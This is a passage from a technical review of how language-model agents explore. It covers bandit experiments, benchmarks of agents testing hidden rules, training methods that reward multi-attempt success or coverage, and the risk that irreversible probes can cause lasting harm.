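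The models were much better at suggesting what to try. Harris and Slivkins asked two small models to pick a shortlist from 1,682 films, then used an upper-confidence-bound rule to find each user's favourites on the list over 1,000 rounds. Ten-film lists from Mistral-7B earned about 735 points, compared with 570 for random lists. GPT-4o did well at a similar task, proposing titles for scientific papers from their abstracts. This is exploration in a narrower sense than in this section's title, because the model only picks the options to test and a separate algorithm decides when to test them.

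### Settling early

Two studies from the summer of 2026 examined whether agents commit too soon. In June, Mehta and Datta (*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, a search tool and ran it ten times on each of 100 questions. They compared the model's internal states across runs at the fourth step. On questions where these states were more similar, the runs also tended to be more similar in length. The correlation between similarity and variation in length was modest (−0.35), and they found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 72B and Phi-3.

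This is weak evidence of too little probing. Runs that had retrieved the same documents naturally ended up in similar states, and the correlation almost vanished once the analysis controlled for text similarity. Similarity was also about as high on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.93 on average) as on questions it usually got right (0.90). Mehta and Datta say that their measure detects stability and cannot show that an agent settled prematurely. Showing that would require observing an agent pass up evidence that would have changed its conclusion.

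The July study, *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. In it, a model handed arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, one of which answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each agent and how well each had done. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to pick one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it, even when it was sometimes the worse one. The upper-confidence-bound rule mostly ended up using the better agent.

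A gap of 0.1 is hard to detect in 50 rounds, so picking the wrong helper is not a serious failure. An agent that tried each helper 25 times and then chose the one with the better record, picking at random if they tied, would still be wrong about 24% of the time. Using the worse helper in every round gives only five fewer correct answers on average than using the better one. The more notable result is that the models almost stopped checking when they still had so little evidence.

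The same behaviour appeared in a larger test, where GPT-5 and three weaker models answered hard science questions and could consult one another. GPT-5 chose the small Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions, despite instructions to balance exploring with exploiting. In a third test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different document, and the useful documents moved between them at random, so no partner stayed useful for long. The agents still often kept to one partner, and choosing partners at random worked better.

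### Free experiments and changing rules

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test. The agent plays a role, such as a security analyst or a factory manager, and chooses one of four actions, from mild to strong, for each case. Each case consists of eight numbers, and a hidden rule that depends on only some of them determines the reward for each action.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may create up to 16 test cases and see the reward each of the four actions would bring in each case, or it may skip testing. Halfway through the episode, the rule changes without warning. One number stops mattering, a different one starts to matter, and the effect of another is reversed. The real cases disappear from the agent's context once it has dealt with them, but its test results and past scores remain.

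In the table, random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100. The last column gives a score, also out of 100, for how accurately the agent could describe what had changed.

| Model | Score | Different tests per episode | Change described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol (2026) | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
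| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna (2026) | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B (2026) | 20.6 | 13 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 12.3 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that more testing doesn't reliably bring better results. This holds among the top three models, where DeepSeek's tested the most and scored the lowest. But the other five rank in the same order by tests as by score, and the rank correlation across all eight is 0.90. That could mean testing helps, or that more capable models do more of everything.

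An experiment with compulsory tests favours the second reading. When the researchers required a minimum number of tests before every batch, the average number of tests rose from 33.9 to 53.8, and the average score fell by 2.0 points. The starting average of 33.9 equals that of the six weaker models, so Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol were probably not included.

Leaving the old cases and their payoffs in the agent's context worked much better. It raised the average score by 9.4 points, and four models gained more than 15. Wang and colleagues infer that the agents can reason from good evidence but choose uninformative tests. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the quality of the tests directly. The old cases also had an advantage over made-up ones because they came from the same population as the cases still to come. But Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the old cases in view, and it cut back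 its own testing more than any other model.

The six models that had been doing clearly better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the rule changed. In the last two batches, they were still between 7 and 19 points below their earlier level. The average score for the whole episode was 6.2 points higher when the rule didn't change.

Agents could have detected the rule change by repeating an old test. The payoffs in a test case contain no noise, so a single different answer shows that the rule has changed. On average, GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old test per episode, GPT-6 Sol repeated seven, and Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated ten. Each model tended to describe the change better in episodes where it repeated more tests. In over a third of the episodes where comparison was possible, the agent described the rule identically before and after the change. For GPT-6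 Luna, the share was 66%.

### When experience replaces checking

An agent in AdaExploreBench has to discover everything for itself, but in ordinary work it often has useful experience from earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues found in November 2026 that this experience can make an agent less likely to run checks it still needs. As the first section described, records of earlier attempts in the context helped the model they studied, Qwen3.5-9B, fix bugs in xarray. Across all four of their environments, the best way of keeping such records raised the success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%.

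Much of the probing that disappeared was no longer needed. In simulated phone and office apps, the model soon stopped looking up documentation it had already used, and its success rate rose from 57.7% to 78.2%. In a simulated laboratory, it looked around rooms less often, and its success rate rose from 15.6% to 53.2%. A fact that stays the same from task to task is worth looking up only once, so an ideal agent would have cut these lookups too.

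In the fourth environment, the model had to repair faulty queries to a financial database. It increasingly submitted a repair without running any query first. Experience also helped least here. The model's success rate ended up between 27.9% and 32.7%, depending on which records it kept, compared with 28.5% when it kept none.

The study doesn't establish that the missing queries caused the small gain. In one task, the model with experience never queried the database in 16 attempts, while the model without experience queried it every time. All 32 attempts failed because the grader required the rows to be in an order that the task never mentioned and no query could have revealed. In another task, a version that never queried the database passed six times out of 16, while one that always queried it passed twice.

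Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained the model further, combining the records with a form of reinforcement learning that compares 16 attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. The model went back to querying the database but still skipped the lookups it no longer needed, and average success reached 51.6%. This suggests that rewarding results can teach a model which checks to keep, although the training changed the model's weights, so this was no longer purely in-context adaptation.

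None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. The newest models with results are GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and neither is its developer's best. The most careful bandit experiments tested models from 2023 and 2024. Their findings may not apply to newer models, since GPT-5-mini read button records perfectly in a test that GPT-4 had failed.

### Certainty equivalence, aimless probing or turn-off?

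GPT-4 came closest to certainty equivalence when it saw the average for each button. It chose the highest average in 99% of rounds and stopped choosing the best button in 60% of runs, much like the greedy rule. The larger Gemma 2 models behaved similarly, but probed even less than the greedy rule in the table, which tries every option once.

When GPT-4 was given only a list of results, it still got stuck, but it chose the button with the best record in only about half of the rounds. A certainty-equivalent agent switches once another option has a better average. GPT-4 often stayed, which looks more like habit or a failure to work out the averages. GPT-5's choice of partners could be greedy or habitual, and telling which would require knowing how often the partner it kept choosing had the better record at the time.

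The agents' failure after the rule change in AdaExploreBench differs from the silent errors in Keskin and Zeevi's simulations because scores dropped sharply and the agents could see the drop. An agent that gave a reasonable probability to a rule change would have started testing again. Many of these agents acted as if they had almost ruled it out. Their instructions didn't mention the possibility, so the fault may lie more in their prior than in how they planned.

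Language models also sometimes probe aimlessly. When GPT-4 had to answer in probabilities, it used all the buttons too evenly, and still did so after 200 rounds. The compulsory tests in AdaExploreBench are probably another case, since they led to more experiments but no better decisions. Both resemble the minimum action sizes and constant test signals that engineers add to cautious controllers.

Nothing in these studies looks like turn-off. The agents acted at full strength even on little evidence. In the database tasks, the model stopped querying as its experience grew, which is the opposite of holding back because of uncertainty. But the tests could hardly have revealed turn-off, because a bandit has no small action and pressing a button tells the agent just as much when it is unsure. None of the studies ran a proper test, which would let the agent choose how large a change to make, vary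 how uncertain it is about the effect, and check whether its actions shrink until it stops learning.

### Other explanations

Poor arithmetic, the simplest rival explanation, accounts for some of the older results but does not explain recent models' results on simple bandit tasks well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost track of long records. But when GPT-4 was given the averages, it became greedier and failed no less often. GPT-5 settled on one partner even though it was shown the running totals. Arithmetic could still matter in tasks like AdaExploreBench, where the agent has to work out a rule from many numbers at once. Leaving the old cases in view added 9.4 points there, but the average score remained far below 100.

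Another possibility is that the models already know enough to need little probing. Prior knowledge clearly helped them choose films to test, and knowledge from earlier tasks made many lookups pointless. But prior knowledge can't justify abandoning one coloured button for another, because the colours carry no information about the payoffs.

Prior knowledge might even cause some of the errors in AdaExploreBench, where the numbers have realistic meanings. All the models were better at detecting when a new factor mattered than when an old one had reversed its effect. Human raters found the reversals less believable, with 77.5% of their ratings favourable, compared with 94.2% for the replacements. A model whose prior knowledge favours the usual direction of an effect may need more evidence to infer the opposite. However, reversals are also harder to report because the agent has to get the direction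 right both before and after the change.

The strongest defence of the models is that greed is often right when few rounds remain. A simple case shows how strong it can be. Suppose the options' payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one try reveals an option's payoff exactly. The best option found so far pays x, and n rounds are left. Trying a new option loses x − 1/2 on average in this round and gains (1 − x)²/2 in each of the n − 1 rounds after it. The two balance when

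x = √n / (√n + 1)

so the agent should stop exploring once it has an option that pays this much. With 49 rounds left, that is 0.875. Over 50 rounds, an agent following this rule tries 5.8 options out of ten on average, or 7.0 out of 20. The larger Gemma 2 models tried 6.5 and 9.

Real bandits are noisy, and a good first result may be luck, so an agent has reason to look further than this. Even so, low coverage alone doesn't prove that an agent explored too little. Comparing the agent with a good rule is more informative, and the results are mixed. With ten options, the Gemma 2 models lost more than the upper-confidence-bound rule did. With 20, the two larger models lost less than the rule, because 50 rounds were too few for it to recover what it lost by exploring more. Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were too short for 20 options.

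The defence fails for GPT-4's 500-round runs, in which an agent stuck on a worse button loses 0.2 points a round and has hundreds of rounds left. It also fails for AdaExploreBench, because tests don't lower the score, which counts only the real cases. An agent on this benchmark should keep testing as long as any result might improve a later choice. Each episode allows up to 192 tests, but GPT-6 Luna ran about 23 and got barely a third of the way from random to perfect choice.

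## Can prompts, added algorithms or further training make them probe better?

Many of the models in the previous section stopped testing too early, and some ran extra tests that did not improve their decisions. Researchers have tried changing a model's prompt, handing its choices to a separate algorithm, and training it differently. Some of these remedies only make a model probe more, while others may teach it to judge when a probe is worthwhile, which is more likely to help in tasks it wasn't prepared for.

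### Doing the arithmetic for the model

GPT-4 explored adequately only when its prompt included a summary of past results. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) went further by calculating the value of trying each option again. The prompt gave each option's average reward and its uncertainty bonus under an upper-confidence-bound rule, so the model only had to add the two numbers for each option and pick the one with the largest total.

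The tests used 16 bandits with 5 or 20 options, and two film-recommendation tasks in which the best choice depended on the user. The table gives win rates. A model's win rate is the percentage of its comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more over 30 runs.

| What the model saw | Gemini 1.5 Flash, bandits | Gemini 1.5 Pro, bandits | Flash, films | Pro, films |
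|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every past choice and result | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Averages and counts | 34.8 | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Averages and bonuses | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| No model, only the rule | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

In the bandit tasks, the bonuses helped no more than a plain summary, and two smaller models did worse with them than with the raw list. The bonuses helped much more in the film tasks, where calculating an average and a bonus requires a separate regression for each film.

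Even so, both models did far worse than the rule that supplied their numbers. Over 1,000 rounds of the success-or-failure bandits, the rule chose the best option 65.0% of the time. Flash, with the bonuses in its prompt, chose it 16.8% of the time, only slightly more than its 14.4% over the first 100 rounds. Schmied and colleagues had found the same gap between calculating and acting in Gemma 2. If the decision only requires adding two numbers for each option and picking the largest total, a line of code does it better, so showing the numbers to a model makes sense only when the model has useful information that the rule lacks.

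The prompt also passes on the rule's failure to consider the horizon or the value of purely informative actions.

### Letting another algorithm decide

Engineers can instead leave the decision to a standard algorithm and use the language model for the parts that need language. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did this with Thompson sampling, in the version that draws one hypothesis and keeps to it for a whole episode. They gave a language model three jobs:

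1. One copy reads a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and proposes one plausible account of how the environment works.
2. A second copy acts as if that account were true until the episode ends.
3. A third copy reads the record of the episode and revises the summary.

In the word game Wordle, for example, the summary describes what the agent knows about the hidden five-letter word, and the first copy proposes a word that fits. Because the summary replaces a probability distribution, the method can be used in tasks where nobody could write out the probabilities.

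The method's success depends on how well the model does each job. In an environment with random transitions, the GPT-4o version's regret kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes, so it never learned to act well. With o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model, regret was about as low as with ordinary Thompson sampling. Performance still got worse as the environment grew, which Arumugam and Griffiths attribute to poor planning when outcomes are random. The proofs that Thompson sampling explores efficiently also assume an exact posterior, which a written summary only approximates.

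Even a good implementation of Thompson sampling never takes an action purely to gain information. Suppose a Wordle player knows that the word ends in IGHT and that *eight*, *fight*, *light*, *might*, *night*, *right*, *sight* and *tight* are equally likely. Thompson sampling draws one of the possible words at random and plays it, which takes 4.5 guesses on average. *Films* can't be the answer, but playing it identifies the answer if it is *fight*, *light*, *might* or *sight*. Starting with *films* and then trying the remaining words one at a time takes 2.75 guesses on average, including *films*.

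*Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the model to predict each option's reward from past results, instead of having it choose an option itself. In the main method, the agent picks the option with the highest prediction. Exploration comes from the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The temperature starts high and falls over time. On four synthetic bandits with 16 options, this method had lower regret than asking the same model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to choose directly.

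Two tests on real text help show when the extra algorithm matters. In one, the options were names of concepts. The model could often tell which name suited a passage, and direct choice did about as well as the combined method. In the other, the options were product tags written as bare numbers, so the model had to learn what they meant by trying them. The combined method did much better on this test, and its lead grew when the options increased from 10 to 30.

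Temperature is a crude substitute for uncertainty, though. In true Thompson sampling, the draws for an option vary less as the agent gathers results from it. A high temperature adds randomness to the predictions for every option, even one the agent has tried 50 times. Lowering the temperature on a schedule therefore resembles the fading random exploration described earlier, and the designer still decides how much the agent explores and when it stops.

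Coding agents have too many possible actions for a bandit algorithm to list. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 candidate actions at each step and compared the internal activity each produced in the model. While the agent was investigating, their system favoured actions unlike its recent ones. Once the agent was writing a patch, the system favoured candidates that agreed with each other. The success rate was 5.4% in the fifth of attempts with the most repetitive internal activity and 33.8% in the least repetitive fifth, although hard tasks may cause both repetition and failure.

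In the main result, selecting among four finished patches by internal agreement solved 48.2% of tasks on average, compared with 44.9% for picking one at random. Comparing the text of the patches worked about as well, at 48.0%. The gain came from choosing among completed attempts, so it does not show that the agent probed better.

### Copying a better explorer

Prompts and outer algorithms leave the model's weights unchanged. Training the model on examples is the most direct way to change its behavior. Nie and colleagues recorded runs of the upper-confidence-bound rule and fine-tuned Flash to predict each choice, much as Laskin and colleagues had done with smaller models.

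Fine-tuning raised Flash's bandit win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%, above the best result for the larger Pro model without fine-tuning. In the film tasks, training on records that included the bonuses brought Flash to 89.3%, close to the rule's 96.4%. Putting five recorded runs in the prompt was less reliable. It could raise Flash to 50.2% on the bandits, but it made Pro worse.

Some of the learning carried over to harder problems. Training on easy bandits with five options raised Flash's win rate on hard ones with 20 options from 34.0% to 48.4%. This is still transfer from one bandit to another, and the result depended heavily on format. Training on bandit histories reduced to statistics gave a win rate of only 28.3%.

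PAPRIKA, a 2025 method by Tajwar and colleagues, trains a model on recorded interactions from many environments. This variety should make it harder for the model to rely on habits that suit only one kind of task. But Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, point out that training on existing records limits a model to imitation, as in the problem with ten doors and a map.

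### Why reward for one attempt discourages probing

Reinforcement learning can in principle teach an agent to probe in ways that no example shows. But it reinforces a probe only through the rewards that come later, and developers usually reward an agent for one attempt at one task and then clear its context. Training therefore doesn't reward learning something that would help only on a second attempt, and it discourages probes that make the first attempt less likely to succeed.

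A probe that helps later in the same attempt can still raise the reward. But even this incentive weakens if the agent trains on the same tasks many times, because it gradually memorizes the answers in its weights. For example, once it has learned that the mug is always on the kitchen counter, searching for the mug wastes steps.

In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument for models that reason through mathematics problems. They prove that, under the usual training objective, a policy that goes straight to the answer and never backtracks can earn the highest possible reward. The objective therefore doesn't favour checks over memorised answers, though the proof doesn't show that training always removes checks.

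In the experiment, one model was limited to 32 tokens per response, too few for much reasoning. It learned to give only the answer. By memorising, it eventually matched the accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens on the training problems, but it did poorly on new ones.

### Rewarding success across several attempts

Jiang and colleagues lengthen the horizon. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting point. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it reads before the next attempt along with the record of the previous one. Each action in the first attempt receives credit for

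reward in attempt 1 + γ × reward in attempt 2 + γ² × reward in attempt 3

where γ is the discount factor. The reflections also receive credit for the reward in the attempt that follows.

Suppose a direct approach succeeds 40% of the time on every attempt. Alternatively, the agent can spend most of its first attempt inspecting its surroundings, which cuts the chance of success to 10% on that attempt and raises it to 90% on later ones. A success ends the task and earns 1 point. The expected discounted rewards are:

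| Discount factor γ | Direct approach | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first attempt counts) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way with γ = 0.6. They compared it with the same model trained on single attempts with GiGPO, the best of four ordinary reinforcement-learning methods they tried. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

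| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, simulated online shopping | Single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, where the agent can uncover hidden information by acting, LaMer does worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some immediate reward for information. In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, LaMer does no worse on the first attempt.

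LaMer's lower first scores may also come from less practice at first attempts. Both methods used 24 training runs per task at each update. With ordinary training, all 24 were first attempts, but LaMer grouped its runs into eight series of up to three, so it had only a third as many first attempts. The scores alone can't show whether deliberate probing or this lack of practice lowered them. LaMer's runs were also more varied than those of the model trained on single attempts, and variety helps on later attempts whether or not the agent chooses its experiments well.

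The best discount factor was 0.6 in Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 in Minesweeper. LaMer can teach an agent when to probe within the kind of series it trained on, but the designer has to decide how much weight to give later attempts.

It also carried over to some unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. The success rate for cooling an object and putting it away was 81.0%, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training. For moving two objects, it was 50.2%, compared with 36.0%. The new chores used familiar actions in a familiar kind of house, so these results are little evidence of whether it would transfer to, for example, an unfamiliar database.

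Summaries helped here too, with success rising from 74.4% to 80.5% in Minesweeper and from 89.1% to 92.8% in Webshop when the agent kept only its reflections and dropped the full record of earlier attempts. The main practical drawback was training time, which roughly doubled because attempts had to run one after another.

### Rewarding exploration itself

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, reward a model directly for what it discovers. For each simulated environment, a program reads the simulator's internal state and lists facts that a thorough explorer should find, such as rooms, objects and the actions that work on them. Coverage is the share of this list that the agent finds:

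coverage = checkpoints found / checkpoints listed

A room counts once the agent has received its description, and an action counts once the agent has carried it out successfully. The program checks this by matching text, so no other model has to judge the exploration.

Models first explored three environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory) and TextCraft (a crafting game). They had no task, only an instruction to explore and a limit of 100 steps. Qwen3-4B then attempted the real tasks using each explorer's notes. The table shows averages across the three environments, and its last column compares Qwen3-4B's success rates with and without the notes.

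| Explorer | Steps taken | Coverage | Effect of its notes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 9 | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 31 | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

More steps did not always mean better exploration. GPT-4.1 found far more than Llama in just over half as many steps. Llama did slightly worse with poor notes than with none. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, already explored thoroughly when asked to, so the weakness is clearest in the small open models.

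Ye and colleagues measured coverage in two models before and after ordinary training on tasks, and it fell in both. In Qwen3-4B, coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%, while the success rate on the tasks rose from 23.4% to 73.9%, so the narrower behaviour was useful on the tasks the model had practised. A model trained only on tasks may also fail to act sensibly when it isn't given one. In one example, a task-trained agent looked around a bedroom once and reported that it was done.

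Behaviour during real tasks is better evidence that the lost exploration matters. In failed attempts, the task-trained agent's repeated-action rate was 63.4%, only 1.0% of its behaviour counted as seeking information, and it never recovered from an error. One such agent found a mug it had to cool but tried to cool it away from the fridge. After the simulator returned a message that nothing had happened, the agent repeated the command until it ran out of steps, although walking to the fridge would have solved the problem.

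To correct this, Ye and colleagues mixed two kinds of practice. For every five attempts at a task, rewarded for success, the model made one exploration run, rewarded for coverage. They tested each trained model both with and without a separate exploration phase. In that phase, the agent explores before it knows its task, writes a summary, and then reads the summary while working. These are the average success rates for Qwen3-4B:

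| Training reward | Straight to the task | Explore first |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task success only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Mixed training with an exploration phase beat ordinary training by 5.6 points, but 3.3 points of that gain remained without the phase. The model had become better at gathering information while it worked. In failed attempts, the repeated-action rate fell to 24.9%, information-seeking rose to 7.5%, and the error recovery rate rose from zero to 20.1%.

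This suggests that the training taught the model something about when to probe, even though the coverage reward counts every checkpoint equally, whether or not a later task will need it. The reward resembles the exploration bonuses that led Klenske and Hennig's cart to investigate an irrelevant slope. During the exploration phase, the agent can't tell which facts will matter. The proportion of exploration also needs tuning. In ALFWorld, one exploration run for every five task attempts gave 92.7% success with the exploration phase. Five exploration runs for every task attempt gave 73.2%, and the model then did better without the phase.

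Ye and colleagues also altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an agent had to do before using them, and adding distractors. The task-trained model's performance dropped substantially, while the model with mixed training lost the least when it explored first. As with LaMer, the test used a familiar kind of environment. Ye and colleagues note that real environments are often too large to explore in advance and propose task-guided exploration as the next step.

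*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewards novelty instead of coverage. The bonus for reaching a state is 1/n, where n is the number of similar states the agent has already seen, so it shrinks as places become familiar. This needs no list of checkpoints. The model also writes tips to itself after each attempt, and training gradually teaches it to act well without them. Together, these changes raised scores over ordinary training by 128.6% in ScienceWorld and 11.3% in Webshop. However, novelty is a weak guide to usefulness, since a room can be new to the agent but irrelevant to its task.

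### When the unknown is the right strategy

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, called BARL, treats a mathematics problem as a Bayes-adaptive decision problem. The unknown is which line of reasoning leads to the right answer. For each training problem, the model produces five solutions, and each candidate answer becomes a hypothesis. At every step, BARL weights each hypothesis by two factors:

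- how probable the model currently finds that answer;
- how well the answer predicted the rewards seen so far, where a step earns reward for making the correct answer more probable.

When the rewards contradict a hypothesis that the model favours, that hypothesis loses weight. The model therefore receives more reward for abandoning a failing approach than for persisting with it.

A toy task shows the effect BARL is meant to have. The model earns a reward by repeating the right symbol three times in a row. That symbol is always 0 or 1 during training, but it is 2 in the test. Ordinary training produced a model that memorised 000 and 111 and failed the test. A model trained with BARL learned to try a new triplet whenever the last one earned nothing, and it did well on the test.

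BARL improved accuracy only slightly on real mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 60.3% across four benchmarks with BARL, compared with 58.4% with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. A simpler method that rewarded progress without weighing hypotheses reached 59.6%, achieving more than half of that gain. The gains on two larger models were smaller.

The savings in computation were larger. To reach a given accuracy, BARL needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO and up to 39% fewer than the progress method. More frequent checking does not explain this, since the untrained model reflected on its reasoning more often than the BARL model and was less accurate. The number of checks was therefore a poor sign of their quality.

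This kind of check adds no outside evidence. During training, rewards indicate whether a step helped, but when the model solves a new problem it has only its own reasoning. That can be enough in mathematics, where the problem statement contains everything needed for the answer, but a coding agent can't learn this way whether a database stores times in UTC. Zhang and colleagues leave coding and other agent tasks to future work.

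### Putting a price on a probe

Testing a poor option in a bandit automatically lowers the score, but the downsides of probing are easier to overlook in the agent experiments. LaMer's discount factor makes a late success worth less than an early one, but a failed attempt does no damage because the environment resets. Ye and colleagues limit the number of exploration steps but don't penalize the agent for the steps it uses.

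By their figures, Claude Opus 4.5 took about 86 steps to write notes that raised the success rate by 8.6 percentage points. As a rough estimate, exploring for a single task is therefore worthwhile only if a success is worth at least 1,000 exploration steps, ignoring any steps the notes save later. If the notes helped equally with ten tasks in the same environment, the threshold would fall to 100 steps. Exploration thus makes most sense for an agent that will do many tasks in one environment.

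Leaving deductions for probes out of the reward also makes it harder to teach an agent which probes to skip. Suppose the coding agent that gives UTC a probability of 0.7 can run its script twice, on different records so that the errors are independent. If the first run gives a match, a second can't change the edit, because UTC remains more likely whatever the result. After a mismatch, a second run can change the edit and is worth 0.97 points on average. The agent should run the script again only after a mismatch, and only if the deduction for a run is less than 0.97 points.

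If the training reward depends only on the edit, an agent that always runs the script twice earns the same reward as one that repeats it only after a mismatch, because both make the same edits. Training therefore doesn't favour the second agent. Subtracting even a small amount from the reward for each run would favour the agent that skips the useless run.

The same reasoning applies to questions for the user. If training doesn't penalize questions, a pointless one doesn't lower the score, and if the penalty is too high, the agent learns to guess instead of asking. CONTRA, mentioned in the first section, filters out some pointless questions, but the inconvenience of a question also depends on the circumstances. A question that takes a user ten seconds to answer at noon can hold up an overnight job until morning, so an agent trained with one fixed penalty would ask too rarely at noon or too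 often overnight.

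## What should an agent do when a probe could cause lasting harm?

A fixed penalty for each probe is enough when a bad probe wastes a few minutes or annoys a user, but not when a probe can do damage that no later action repairs. For example, a coding agent that deletes a database to find out whether anything depends on it learns the answer only after the data is gone.

### Uncertain effects, variable results and traps

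So far, caution has meant holding back an action because its effect is uncertain. In everyday speech, the word also covers disliking variable results and avoiding traps, which are states the agent cannot recover from. An agent can have any of these habits without the others.

The cautious controller makes smaller adjustments only to lower its average loss, and it rates a steady loss and a variable loss as equally bad if their averages are the same.

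An agent that avoids variable results would reject the earlier four-round plan that begins with an untried documentation index. The plan averages 2.433 points, versus 2.4 for using the familiar search throughout, but half the time it earns only 1.8. A low score does no lasting harm, since the agent can go back to the search.

An agent that avoids only traps can still act boldly. It may rewrite forty functions in a disposable copy of the repository but refuse to run a one-line command that deletes the user's only copy of some data. Making an action smaller gives little protection against traps, because a small action can be as irreversible as a large one.

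### When a failed try can end the game

An agent that maximises average reward needs no special rule against traps, as long as its hypotheses include them. To see how much a trap changes the best plan, suppose that in the four-round example each failure of the index has probability q of ending the game, perhaps by locking the agent's account. The agent then earns nothing in the remaining rounds.

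The plan is still to try the index, continue while it succeeds, and go back to the search after a failure. The table shows what the first failure puts at risk.

| First failure | Probability | Reward still to come | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1/2 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Round 2 | 1/6 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Round 3 | 1/12 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

A failure in round 4 puts nothing at risk because no rounds remain. The products add up to 1.15, so the plan is worth

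2.433 − 1.15q

This equals the 2.4 points from searching when q = 0.0333 / 1.15, or about 2.9%. If more than about one failure in 35 is fatal, the agent should never try the index. At that threshold, the whole plan has only a 2.2% chance of ending the game early, but that is enough to cancel the small gain from probing.

A longer horizon always made the index more attractive when there were no traps, but with traps it also puts more reward at risk. With five rounds, the break-even value of q rises to 5.2%, because the agent can benefit from a success in more rounds. Now suppose 1,000 rounds remain and q is 5%. The agent's first try has a 2.5% chance of ending the game, which lowers its expected reward by about 15 points. Even if that try revealed the index's true success rate, knowing it would add only about 7 points, because every later failure would carry the same risk. The agent should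 start with the search and leave the index until near the end, when it has less to lose.

### Why regret guarantees assume that mistakes can be undone

Suppose that button A always gives 0.5 points and button B either gives 1 point every time or ends the game at the first press. The agent can't tell which without pressing B. If B is safe, the agent misses out on 0.5 points each round it presses A instead. If B ends the game, an agent that presses it misses out on 0.5 points from A in every round that would have followed.

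No matter when the agent presses B, its regrets over T rounds in the safe world and the deadly world add up to about 0.5T. Its regret is therefore about 0.25T or more in at least one of them, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per round will fall towards zero in both.

Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming ergodicity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, define this as the condition that a suitable policy can reach every state from every other state, so the agent can recover from any mistake. They note that agents designed for slowly growing regret under this assumption fall into traps if traps exist. They also consider the assumption more dangerous than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one that relies on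 every mistake being reversible may fail catastrophically when a mistake isn't.

### The danger of trying everything

A designer might settle for a weaker goal called asymptotic optimality. It requires the agent to eventually do as well as possible from its current situation, in every environment a computer program could simulate. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

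Cohen and colleagues prove that even this goal is dangerous. Their argument starts with an agent that stops trying some course of action, say after 50 attempts:

1. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the 51st attempt, which brings the highest possible reward forever.
2. The agent has the same history in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. It therefore never makes the 51st attempt, and in the second world it misses the reward.
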